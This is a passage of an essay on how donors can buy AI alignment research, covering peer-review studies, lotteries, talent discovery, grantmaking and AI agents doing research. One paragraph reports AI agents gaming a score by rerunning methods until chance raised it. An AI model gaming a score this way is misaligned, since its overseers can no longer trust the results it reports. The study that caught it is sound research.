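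Reviewers' scores predicted a good deal even among applicants with similar records, so reviewers evidently saw something in the proposals that a CV didn't contain and weren't merely rewarding famous names. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren, who had studied the effect of NIH grants with Jacob, concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue". They were best at identifying exceptional work. A score one standard deviation worse went with 16 per cent fewer papers among the most cited 5 per cent, and 22 per cent fewer among the most cited 0.1 per cent.

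*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. It included only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. If you picked one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better score about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Grants with scores of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but citations differed little among grants with scores from 3 to 20. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 334 produced no citations.

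The two findings are compatible. Fang and colleagues themselves estimate that each additional point is associated with about 9.6 fewer citations, so a grant that scores ten points worse would receive nearly a hundred fewer on average. But the standard deviation across Li and Agha's grants was 574 citations, much larger than a difference of a hundred between any two of them. An agency that funds thousands of grants will therefore gain noticeably by following the scores, while the engineer, who can fund two people, would hardly notice a benefit.

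Fang and colleagues may also have underrated the reviewers, because they compared grants from different fields. A good grant in a small field may collect fewer citations than a poor one in a large field, which makes scores look less informative than they are. They also couldn't adjust for the year of the award, and they warned that this biases the result in the other direction. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH became choosier, so recent grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided both problems by comparing grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year.

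Neither study could follow the applicants whom the NIH rejected, so neither could show whether reviewers systematically turn away the most original people. Li and Agha thought this unlikely, because funded grants with better scores tended to produce more high-impact papers. They also noticed that the grants with scores worse than 50, about 1 per cent of the total, did better than their scores would suggest. Officials had funded these out of order. A well-informed official who makes rare exceptions may therefore find people whom a committee would miss.

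### Lotteries and small bets

Since reviewers could barely tell good proposals apart, Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best fifth and the agency choose among those at random or according to its priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council had already adopted a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

Li and Agha's figures allow a rough estimate of how much research a lottery would lose. In their full comparison, expected citations fall by about 1.6 per cent for each additional point. If an agency that can fund a tenth of its applications draws lots among the best fifth instead of funding the best tenth, it loses about 7 per cent of its citations. It also loses about 11 per cent of its papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent, and probably more, because scores are most informative near the top. A lottery is worth that loss if it saves scientists enough time writing and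 reviewing proposals, though someone still has to identify the best fifth. An agency could avoid part of the loss by funding the top two percentiles outright and drawing lots for the rest.

Reviewers' weak predictions are also a reason to make many small grants rather than a few large ones. Suppose a hundred people apply, one of whom would find a crucial insight if paid for a year, and a funder can afford ten salaries. Choosing ten at random gives a 10 per cent chance of including the right person. Reviewers good enough to double that chance would raise it to 20 per cent. But if the funder gives all ten salaries to the reviewers' favourite, who is twice as likely as a random applicant to be the right person, the chance is only 2 per cent. Concentrating the money would be justified only if the reviewers' favourite were the right person one time in five, or if the right person needed all ten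 salaries to succeed.

Even when funders can't predict well who will succeed, a lottery needs a minimum standard to exclude people who have no chance. Setting that standard may be the hardest part on a problem like alignment, where experts disagree about whose work is any good.

### Talent that nobody has tried out

Reviewers find it especially hard to judge people who have never done the job. Terviö (2009), in *Superstars and Mediocrities*, studied labour markets in which talent is revealed only on the job, and to everyone. An employer that tries out newcomers pays for all the failures, while rivals can bid for the successes. Newcomers can't afford to pay for their own trial, and they can't commit to staying afterwards at a low wage. Employers therefore compete for experienced people, and too many mediocre workers keep their jobs.

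A simple example shows how large the loss can be. Suppose talent is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a career lasts sixteen years, with employers learning how good a person is in the first year. An employer that thinks one year ahead keeps anyone above 50, because a newcomer's expected talent is 50. In the long run, the average talent in the industry is 72. If employers instead kept only people above 80 and gave all the other jobs to newcomers, the average would rise to 80. The industry would also try out more than twice as many newcomers each year, and so discover more than twice as many people from the top 1 per cent.

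*The Survival of Mediocre Superstars in the Labor Market* (2022) tested the theory with four decades of performance data from professional sport. About 40 per cent of experienced hires were mediocre in Terviö's sense, meaning that the workforce would have been better in the long run if a newcomer had taken the job. More than a fifth were worse than the average recent newcomer. But replacing all the mediocre hires would have raised average ability by only 0.1 standard deviations. That gain is modest unless a field depends mainly on the few exceptional people whom employers would discover this way.

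So talent can look scarce because nobody has paid to discover it, which is one possible answer to Autor's question about what causes scarcity. A donor is better placed than an employer to pay for trying people out, because if she cares about solving the problem, she loses nothing when another organisation hires the person she discovered.

Some donors already do this in alignment. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $250,000 to the student-run summer programme that later became MATS, which trains people for research on AI safety. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now takes about a hundred at a time. It accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, which implies 1,400 to 2,500 applications per cohort. It reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

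That figure shows that employers want the alumni, but it doesn't show that the alumni are solving the problem. Terviö's argument requires a trial to reveal talent, and a few months may reveal very little about someone's talent for a question that takes ten years to answer. A trial can still identify people who work hard, write clearly and learn quickly, and employers may end up selecting for those qualities.

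### Large offers to famous mathematicians

Funders could avoid having to identify unknown talent by hiring people of proven ability. In 2022, LessWrong users argued about why MIRI did not hire the world's best mathematicians. Many users believed it had more money than it could use. Their usual example was Terence Tao, who won a Fields Medal in 2006. Some proposed paying him $500,000 to spend six months of each year on alignment, and others suggested $10 million for six months.

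At $110,000 a year, $500,000 buys about four and a half years of an average researcher's time, so Tao would have to achieve nine times as much per month as an average researcher to justify that offer. A $10 million offer would require about 180 times as much. One participant thought the best mathematicians might be more than a thousand times as good as average researchers. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that a thousandfold advantage carried over to alignment, and Tao would otherwise achieve nothing, he would be worth ten average researchers in expectation. That is barely enough to justify the $500,000 offer and far too little to justify $10 million.

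Sceptics doubted that mathematical ability would carry over to alignment. They argued that alignment lacks people who can tell which problems matter in an unexplored area, and that a career in pure mathematics neither trains nor tests that skill. Defenders replied that the most famous mathematicians are famous for opening new areas, and that Tao is also good at modelling messy things, such as how a boat can sail faster than the wind. One defender found it laughable that a young field with no agreed methods might assess Tao and declare him unsuitable. A sceptic answered that an English professor could reasonably judge that Tao had no gift for writing.

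Yudkowsky's doubts about paying geniuses $5 million each suggest that he was among the sceptics. But this objection bears more on how much to spend than on whether to spend anything. Even a small chance that Tao's ability would carry over might justify paying him an ordinary professor's salary for six months.

Other participants doubted that Tao would accept. Leading academics, mostly in machine learning and computer science, had frequently refused offers of more than $500,000 a year. They are used to such offers and have chosen universities anyway, perhaps because they care more about status and freedom than money. A clumsy offer might look like a bribe and put someone off the subject for good. Apart from that risk, the funder loses almost nothing if the person refuses, so a low chance of acceptance is a poor reason not to ask. Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company DeepMind, said on a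 podcast that he had talked to Tao about working on AI safety. Hassabis hoped the world's best scientists would join the effort as AI systems approached a dangerous level.

Participants who favoured large offers often cited the Manhattan Project. Others replied that it had a thriving field of nuclear physics to draw on and a concrete engineering problem to solve, so its leaders could tell whether the work was succeeding. A funder who can't recognise progress may pay for something else by mistake. Some LessWrong users thought this had happened at OpenAI, which attracted talent and money partly to make AI safe but, in their view, mainly made AI more powerful.

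### Whether employers had really tried

Several people in the dispute thought MIRI had hardly tested what money could do. Its website recommended that, before applying, would-be research fellows attend a workshop, go to several meetings of a local group and publish new ideas on an online forum. The last workshop listed was in 2018, and the local group nearest to Tao's office was about six hours away by car. One software engineer who had published alignment research said MIRI took months to reply with a single dismissive sentence, while he found an ordinary software job in less than a month.

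A critic suggested paying a recruitment firm, which might cost $50,000 to $100,000 per hire. That is less than an average researcher's annual salary, so the fee would be worth paying if the firm found someone even moderately better who stayed for several years. Defenders of MIRI doubted that a recruiter who could find good programmers would know how to find good alignment researchers, which is the same problem Wentworth described.

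A former member of MIRI's recruiting team said the organisation never put much effort into hiring because it had too few managers to supervise new staff. If so, more money does little by itself, but paying for a good manager may make several later hires useful.

### Fewer people or lower salaries

A funder who can't persuade famous people to move must decide what to pay everyone else. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called dy objected to paying AI safety researchers in the world's most expensive cities only slightly less than they could earn at Google. A funder could hire twice as many people at half the salary. dy argued that the best researchers care more about prestige and helpful colleagues than about pay, so having twice as many colleagues might make up for the lower salary. Much of the important progress in universities comes from doctoral students and postdocs, who earn far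 less than Google's researchers. Funders could also support people in India or Europe who would prefer to stay there.

Others in the discussion replied that salaries roughly track skill, and that hiring the most competent people matters much more than avoiding pay that looks excessive. Shockley's figures support this reply, because he found that the best researchers' output exceeded the average by far more than their pay did.

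Suppose a funder has $2.2 million a year, enough for ten researchers at $220,000 or twenty at $110,000, and an exceptional researcher is worth fifty average ones. If one of the ten is exceptional, that group is worth 59 average researchers. The group of twenty is worth 69 if it also includes one exceptional researcher, but only 20 if the lower salary attracts none. Lower salaries can therefore be the better choice even if they halve the share of exceptional researchers, though not if they drive all of them away.

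If the funder could recognise the exceptional person, it wouldn't have to choose, because it could pay that person $220,000 and everyone else $110,000. It would pay everyone a high salary partly because it doesn't know whom to pay more. Raising salaries may also achieve little if every funder in a field does it at once, since part of the extra money would then go on higher pay for the same people, as Goolsbee found for federal research.

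### A shortage of grantmakers

Funders need staff to find people, and may run out of staff before they run out of money. In May 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to distribute about $1 billion from its main donor for AI work that year, and appealed for more grantmakers. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. It said that if it didn't fill a post, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. Two months earlier, a former employee had guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work full time.

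He said that guess took him twenty minutes, and both he and Coefficient Giving were trying to persuade people to become grantmakers. But even if the true number is twice as high, grantmakers have very little time for each decision. Someone who directs $30 million a year has to commit more than an average researcher's annual salary every working day.

A commenter who had sometimes made grants for another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, didn't believe that a lack of staff could leave so much money unspent. He named five organisations, including MATS and METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, and thought each could use another $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then distribute millions. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and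 Flourishing Fund should stop using it if it doesn't.

Coefficient Giving replied that an organisation can have room for more money because it may want other donors, its extra projects may be worthwhile but below Coefficient Giving's standard, or it may be waiting for a review that nobody has had time to do. The new staff would spend much of their time looking for gaps in the field and persuading capable people to start organisations to fill them, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

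Whether funders should wait depends on how much waiting improves their grants. If a quick grant to a known organisation does 70 per cent as much good as a carefully chosen one, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the delay reduces the careful grant's value by less than 30 per cent. According to the same appeal for staff, many employees of AI companies expect AI research to become fully automated within a year or two. Anyone who shares that expectation should think a year's delay would greatly reduce a grant's value, which strengthens the commenter's case.

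The NIH evidence partly supports him too. If AI grantmakers rank acceptable proposals no better than NIH reviewers do, choosing among those proposals by lottery would lose perhaps a tenth of the benefit, far less than leaving the money unspent. But a lottery can't pick an organisation that nobody has founded yet, and a poor AI grant may speed up the technology the funder considers dangerous, whereas a poor biology grant usually just wastes money. Another commenter thought Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight.

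The shortage of grantmakers may be an example of the failure Terviö described. Coefficient Giving said it had hired several successful grantmakers straight from university or soon afterwards, and a commenter pointed out that they had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Coefficient Giving also extended its application deadline because too few people applied. It might find more grantmakers by giving unfamiliar candidates small budgets and seeing what they fund.

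A small donor can sometimes spot talent that a large funder has no time to look for. If the engineer has worked for years with a colleague who would make an excellent researcher, she knows things about that person that no grantmaker could learn in a day. She could pay for a year's trial without waiting for anyone else to recognise the colleague's talent, provided she is judging the colleague's work and not just backing a friend.

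## Whether money can buy research from AI systems

A donor who can't find the right researchers, or can't persuade them to move, may be able to pay for AI systems to do research instead. AI systems don't need to be recruited, and a second copy costs no more to run than the first. If their work can replace a person's, money might buy research in proportion to the amount spent long after a field has run out of people to hire.

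### Adding to human work or multiplying it

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a 2025 LessWrong note by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, describes two simple models. In the additive model, solving a problem takes a certain amount of research, and work by people and AI systems counts toward the same total. In the multiplicative model, people instead direct the AI systems and judge their results, and output is the amount of AI work multiplied by how well these supervisors understand the subject.

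The table starts with ten units of human work and lets AI either add ninety units or multiply the human work by ten.

| Change | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 90 = 100 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Twice the human contribution | 110 | 200 |
| Ten times the AI contribution | 910 | 1,000 |
| Both | 920 | 2,000 |
| No human contribution | 90 | 0 |

As AI improves, human work shrinks to about 1 per cent of the total in the additive model. In the multiplicative model, each unit of human work becomes ten times as valuable, which is why Gietelink Oldenziel thinks people should build up research experience now.

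The models also differ in whether two average researchers equal one who is twice as good. If a field can afford 100 units of AI work, then in the additive model the pair and the better researcher each add two units, for a total of 102. In the multiplicative model, the two average researchers direct 50 units each and produce 100 in total, while the better one directs all 100 and produces 200. The pair can also produce 200 if a donor buys each of them the full 100 units, so the advantage of rare insight depends partly on the price of AI work.

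One commenter on the note doubted that supervision would hold research back for long. This commenter expected more benefit from better ways to check and control AI systems, which would let people safely use more powerful ones. Another found language models useful only for questions whose answers the commenter almost knew already, because the models usually gave several convincing wrong answers first. This second commenter suggested that AI multiplies a user's competence, which can be negative. If so, more AI work would leave people who judge it poorly worse off.

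### Proofs at $300 a problem

The clearest prices for AI research come from mathematics. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, describes a test on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of such problems, to pick ones he considered important and difficult. Each of five AI models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its answer in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

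Four models solved none of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, in attempts that cost $218 and $247. Epoch AI then gave it more attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups, and it solved three more. Astra's first run cost about $20,000, and all its attempts cost over $220,000. Including failed attempts, the first two solutions cost about $10,000 each and the next three about $67,000 each, so the average of $44,000 is a poor guide for donors to what the next solution would cost.

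The engineer's two researchers also cost $220,000 a year, and few pairs of average mathematicians solve five problems of this standard in a year. But a donor who wanted one particular problem solved would have had only about a 7 per cent chance.

The results of repeated attempts at the same problem were far from independent. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but never solved some others despite 172 attempts in total. Paying for more attempts by the same model is a little like hiring more of the imagined copies of Yudkowsky. More attempts did sometimes help, since Astra solved each of two problems in only one of three attempts.

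The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems cost about $1,600 in total, so nearly all the money went to failed attempts. A mathematician who could have picked those five problems beforehand would have saved almost two researchers' salaries, though perhaps nobody could have.

The test may also understate what the money could buy, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An earlier AI proof about distances between points took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

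### Alignment problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results. A method's score was the percentage of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closed. The best methods reduced all ten behaviours on tests the agents had never seen.

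Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours and together covered seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the computers that trained the small models, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

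Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. If the quality of both sides' ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only 1.0. The agents could therefore have won just by making more attempts, though a donor might not mind, since her money can buy more attempts.

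Anthropic's most striking figures also exaggerate the difference. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the researchers' figure is an average over six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

Human insight seemed to add nothing at the start of a search. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a researcher's idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already built the tests and written most of the literature that the agents used. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods followed one published technique. Without the literature review, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap, down from 29.4 per cent, though there was only one run of each kind.

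Someone also has to watch for cheating. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 methods, usually because an agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by chance. They did not report any of the 39 as a success.

### Questions without a score

The same model did much worse when the task had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for the model and a separate allowance for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

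The two agents debugged their computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and each wrote a complete paper. The graders rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The graders thought the agents' initial ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents had abandoned those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting a change in data, failed, and argued that no such method could work, which the grader called "a huge leap".

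AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a new approach.

More money would probably not have fixed these papers, because both agents finished with over half of the $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent the same budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

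Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the graders mostly complained about poor choices of data and faulty reasoning, which a neutral reader would probably have noticed too.

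A donor could afford many failed papers at $3,000 each, but somebody has to read them. If an expert needs two days to judge each paper, a hundred papers take 200 working days, or most of a year. The multiplicative model describes this shortage of expert judgment, which is worse for a donor who can't judge the work herself.

### A boundary that keeps moving

So far, money has bought research from AI most clearly where a computer can check the answer. An agent can then fail hundreds of times at little cost, and nobody needs to work out why. Without an automatic check, extra attempts add to the workload of the few people able to assess them.

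But AI systems have quickly begun to solve problems that recently seemed too hard for them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, school mathematics was still a challenge for them in mid-2024, and by the end of 2025 they were solving problems meant only for top experts. All 68 of Bloom's problems were open in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 as solved by 29 October. People solved some of the 17, but many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch AI doesn't say what those proofs cost, so a donor can't work out what she would have paid for them.

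In alignment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) had already reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. That task also had a measurable result. These successes show that AI systems can solve harder problems, but they are poor evidence that the systems can tell which questions are worth asking.

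Still, the rejected papers may not show what newer models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol, which repeated the same mistakes, solved none of the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test, while its successor solved two. Nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues asked for predictions beforehand also wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors. Some of the agents' other weaknesses, such as losing track of time and money, look easier to fix than bad judgement about what a result is worth.

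People can also bring more problems within AI's reach by turning vague questions into ones with checkable answers. A commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's note recommended working now on problems where a few years of effort could make it easy for AI to speed up progress. Someone who designs a good test may contribute more than someone who passes it, because the test allows many cheap attempts, but designing it may require rare insight. Even a measurable goal can be the wrong one. Chen and colleagues found that training against a single benchmark gave improvements that didn't carry over to other benchmarks.

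### Saving money for better AI

A donor might do well to wait if research by AI systems will soon be much better value. William MacAskill argued this to his colleague Tom Davidson in the Forethought podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. MacAskill and Davidson thought a donor's investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that most philanthropic spending should happen during the explosion, when AI workers would remove the need to hire people.

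MacAskill estimated in a draft that a large donor might want to give 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) thought it should be 30 to 50 per cent in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a post for the charitable funding platform Manifund. Manifund has an interest in early giving, and the post suggests $100 million for Manifund's own grant programme, but its main argument deserves an answer.

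Someone who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of the year's philanthropic funding. If she waits for it to grow to $10 billion, other donors with shares in AI companies will also be ten times richer. Carol N imagines them giving a trillion dollars a year, of which her $10 billion would be 1 per cent. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* gives a lower, very uncertain estimate of perhaps $400 billion in assets today, with about a tenth spent each year. After tenfold growth, annual giving would be about $400 billion, and her share would be about 2.5 per cent.

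Judging a gift by its share of total funding assumes logarithmic returns. Under that assumption, cheaper AI work doesn't help the donor who waited, because it lets everyone's dollars buy more research. If returns were linear, her $10 billion would buy at least ten times as much research as $1 billion does now, and waiting would look much better. She might also be right to wait if the newly rich donors will ignore the problem she wants to fund research on.

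A commenter on the post quoted the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought late money would arrive either after humanity had lost or when it was winning and had plenty of funding. Carol N replied that MacAskill believes the futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in value, so money could still do a lot of good after the extinction risk had passed. But Carol N also feared that if donors are handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, people have already given up control.

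Carol N also objects that organisations need time to work out what to do and to earn trust. MacAskill similarly worries that good philanthropy may depend on real-world learning that has to happen in order. If a problem needs ten years of sequential steps, a donor who waits five years for cheap AI labour can't have an answer before year fifteen. A donor who starts now could have one by year ten, using AI, once it is cheap, for the work that can be done in parallel.

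MacAskill agrees that some of the best spending now is on things that will make later giving more effective. How much to spend this way depends on which of Gietelink Oldenziel's models is right. Suppose a donor has $1 billion that would grow to buy $10 billion of AI work. If she spends $500 million now on training researchers, she can buy only $5 billion of AI work later. In the multiplicative model, this is the better choice if the training more than doubles the field's understanding. In the additive model, the researchers would themselves have to do as much research as the $5 billion of AI work she gave up.

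MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A large donor may run out of good projects to fund this year, but someone with $220,000 to give needs to find only one or two.

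## Donating or doing the research oneself

Whether she gives now or later, the engineer has to compare giving with doing the research herself. She should do it herself if her contribution, minus that of the person who would otherwise get the job, exceeds what her donations would buy.

Suppose someone can either take a research job or donate enough to pay for two researchers, and count a year of each researcher's work as 1. If a year of her own work would be worth 5 and the next candidate's 2, taking the job adds 3 and donating adds 2, so she should take the job. If her work would be worth only 3, taking the job adds 1, because the employer would otherwise hire the candidate whose work is worth 2. She should then donate, even though her work would be worth three times that of each researcher she would fund.

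The simpler test is whether she would be more than twice as productive as each researcher she could fund. This leaves out the person who might have done the work in her place. The test gives the right answer if there is no such person, for instance if she lives on savings and works alone. If she lives on a grant that would otherwise have paid an average researcher, her work has to be worth more than three times that researcher's.

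### What happens to the next candidate

People who miss out on one research job often take another. If the next candidate joins a different group working on the same problem, that group turns away someone else, who may then displace a third person. Research on the problem loses only the work of the person who finally leaves it. If that person is an average researcher, the engineer whose work is worth 3 adds 2 by taking the job, the same as by donating. If the next candidate instead leaves research to write advertising software, the engineer adds 1.

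Sometimes nobody else would fill a research post. An organisation can spend more than a year finding, choosing and training someone, and has to start again if that person turns out to be wrong for the job. Someone who can fill a post that would otherwise stay empty should subtract nothing for a replacement's work when estimating how much they would add.

The cost of supervision makes small differences in ability matter more. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) gives an example with invented figures. Three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. After subtracting that cost, they add $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The first candidate produces 36 per cent more than the second but is worth five times as much to the organisation.

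The same deduction applies to the people a donor pays for. If each of the two researchers the engineer funds takes up senior researchers' time that would have produced half a unit of work, her donation adds one unit instead of two.

### If average researchers add little

Suppose a field uses only its best result and already has a hundred researchers. As calculated earlier, a newcomer whose results are typically one standard deviation above average is roughly eight times as likely as an average newcomer to produce that best result. Someone half a standard deviation above average is about three times as likely, and someone 0.9 above is about seven times as likely. The table uses these multiples for the engineer and her replacement.

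| Situation | Her work | Replacement's work | Working adds | Donating adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Contributions add up, and she is less able | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contributions add up, but the post would stay empty | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Only the best result counts | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Only the best result counts, and the replacement is nearly as able | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
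| Average researchers have no chance, but she has one | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average researchers have no chance, and nor does she | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If only the best result counts, a modest advantage over the next candidate is enough to justify direct work. In the fourth row, the engineer is half a standard deviation better than her replacement, so she should do the research herself. If she were only a tenth of a standard deviation better, she should donate instead. To decide, she would need to know quite precisely how she compares with her replacement, whom she has probably never met.

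If average researchers have no chance of making progress, paying two of them achieves nothing, and someone above the minimum ability needed should do the research herself, even if she is only slightly above it. Someone below the minimum does harm by taking a job from a person who could have made progress. She should instead pay for assistants to able researchers, fund a search for more of them, or give to a different problem. The choice depends on whether she is above the minimum, which she may not know.

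### Trying research for a year

Suppose the engineer has ten years to work on the problem. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that her research would be worth 10 a year and an 80 per cent chance that it would be worth 1, which averages 2.8. Her salary as a researcher would otherwise pay an average researcher, whose work is worth 1 a year, so doing the research herself adds 1.8 a year. Donating adds 2. If she had to commit today for all ten years, she should donate, which would add 20 in total.

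But she can do research for one year and then decide. The total she can expect depends on how much the year tells her.

| What the trial year reveals | Expected total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so she goes back to donating | 19.8 |
| It recognises half of exceptional researchers and wrongly passes one ordinary researcher in ten | 24.7 |
| Exactly how good she is | 32.4 |

She loses little if the trial is uninformative and gains a great deal if it works. With a perfect test, she should try research if she thinks her chance of being exceptional is above about 3 per cent. This threshold rises to about 9 per cent with the unreliable test in the second row. Both figures assume that an exceptional researcher is worth ten average ones, and a higher ratio would lower them.

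For a long-horizon problem, even the second row may be optimistic. After a 2018 recruitment round, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that staff usually couldn't tell which candidates would suit a general research job until about two months into an in-person trial. Judging whether someone will make progress on a question no one else has answered must take longer.

An engineer can learn about her prospects in research before giving up her salary. Few salaried engineers are paid for an extra hour in the evening, so she can do research in her spare time without donating less, though she will have less time to rest. Applying for a job takes a few days. According to 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist organisations it surveyed accepted under 10 per cent of applicants, but some people who nearly didn't apply got the job. She doesn't need to decide until someone offers her a job, and an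 offer is evidence that the employer prefers her to the next candidate.

In *Focusing on donations vs. impact through direct work*, a discussion from around 2021, one participant guessed that at most the ablest 3 per cent of people in rich countries could get the kinds of direct work that do the most good, and advised trying for those jobs first and donating if that failed. Another put the share nearer 1 per cent. A former Google employee thought that nearly all the effective altruists they had worked with there were in the top 3 per cent, but that far fewer than half would end up in direct work more useful than their donations. Many of them could do the work if somebody assigned them to the right job, but starting one's own project is a nuisance, and a comfortable job is hard to leave.

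That is a guess about people much like the engineer, and it suggests she should judge her willingness to persist without instructions as well as her ability. A trial year of working on her own would test both.

### Money as a common measure

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a general case for giving money in his 2009 essay *Money: The Unit of Caring*. He started from a principle he credited to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, that a rational agent should divide its resources so that moving a little from one task to another brings no gain. The agent can then compare everything worth doing in a common currency, and Yudkowsky wrote that in our society this currency is money.

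He wanted people who care about results to stop treating donated money as a lesser form of help than donated time. Towards the end, *Money* says that someone who is never willing to spend any money on a thing doesn't care about it. One reader gave the example of a programmer who serves soup at a homeless shelter, when the wages from the same hours of programming could pay several people to serve it.

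A programmer who wants to help a shelter should give money rather than serve soup, because serving soup doesn't use her skills. If the shelter's database were broken, the same reasoning would favour helping in person. The argument therefore supports donating for an engineer who would make an average researcher, but not for one who would make an exceptional one. It also assumes that money can buy research progress. By 2022 Yudkowsky himself thought it mostly couldn't in AI alignment.

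Grilo (2025), in *Donating more and better is the best strategy to maximise impact*, argues for donating with the example of an employee who is 10 per cent better than the next candidate, so that by working she adds a tenth of what the job produces. If she gives a tenth of her salary to an organisation ten times as cost-effective as her employer, her gift does as much good as a whole salary spent by her employer. If a salary buys exactly one job's worth of work, giving does ten times as much good as working.

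Grilo estimates that the ratio between organisations is far above 10, because he thinks some animal charities do vastly more good than anything that helps people. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that this mixed a view about causes with a question about careers. He said anyone who believed it should work for those charities or earn as much as possible to donate to them. But Grilo's argument doesn't depend on switching causes. He cited Benjamin Todd's view that the best interventions within one area may be 10, and perhaps 100, times as effective as the average.

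Nanda's second objection was that the calculation needs a term for converting money into labour, and that Grilo had in effect set it at one to one, which Nanda thought "patently false". Grilo answered that a well-run organisation shifts money between salaries and other spending until an extra dollar would do as much good in one as in the other. He said anyone who disagrees should explain why AI safety organisations are paying their staff too little or buying too much computing power.

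This is Omohundro's principle again, and it applies only to the last person an organisation hires. An employer who gets the balance right will keep hiring until the next researcher is worth no more than the salary, but the best researcher on the staff may still be worth many salaries. Suppose one of Shockley's best researchers produces ten times the average output for twice the average pay, and a replacement would produce five times the average output. Doing the research adds as much as five average researchers, while donating a tenth of a salary that size adds as much as two, even if the money goes to an organisation ten times as cost-effective. Grilo's conclusion still holds for a person who is 10 per cent better than the next candidate at an ordinary job.

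Tom Davidson asked whether everyone in direct work should then quit if that would double their salary. Grilo did the calculation for someone who donates a tenth of her salary. Before quitting, she does 0.1 units of good by working and 1 by donating. Afterwards, she does 2 by donating and none by working, so her total rises by 82 per cent, from 1.1 units to 2. If the work in her old job were worth ten salaries instead of one, she would already have been doing 2 units of good, and quitting for the higher salary would not increase her total.

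### What employers would accept for a lost employee

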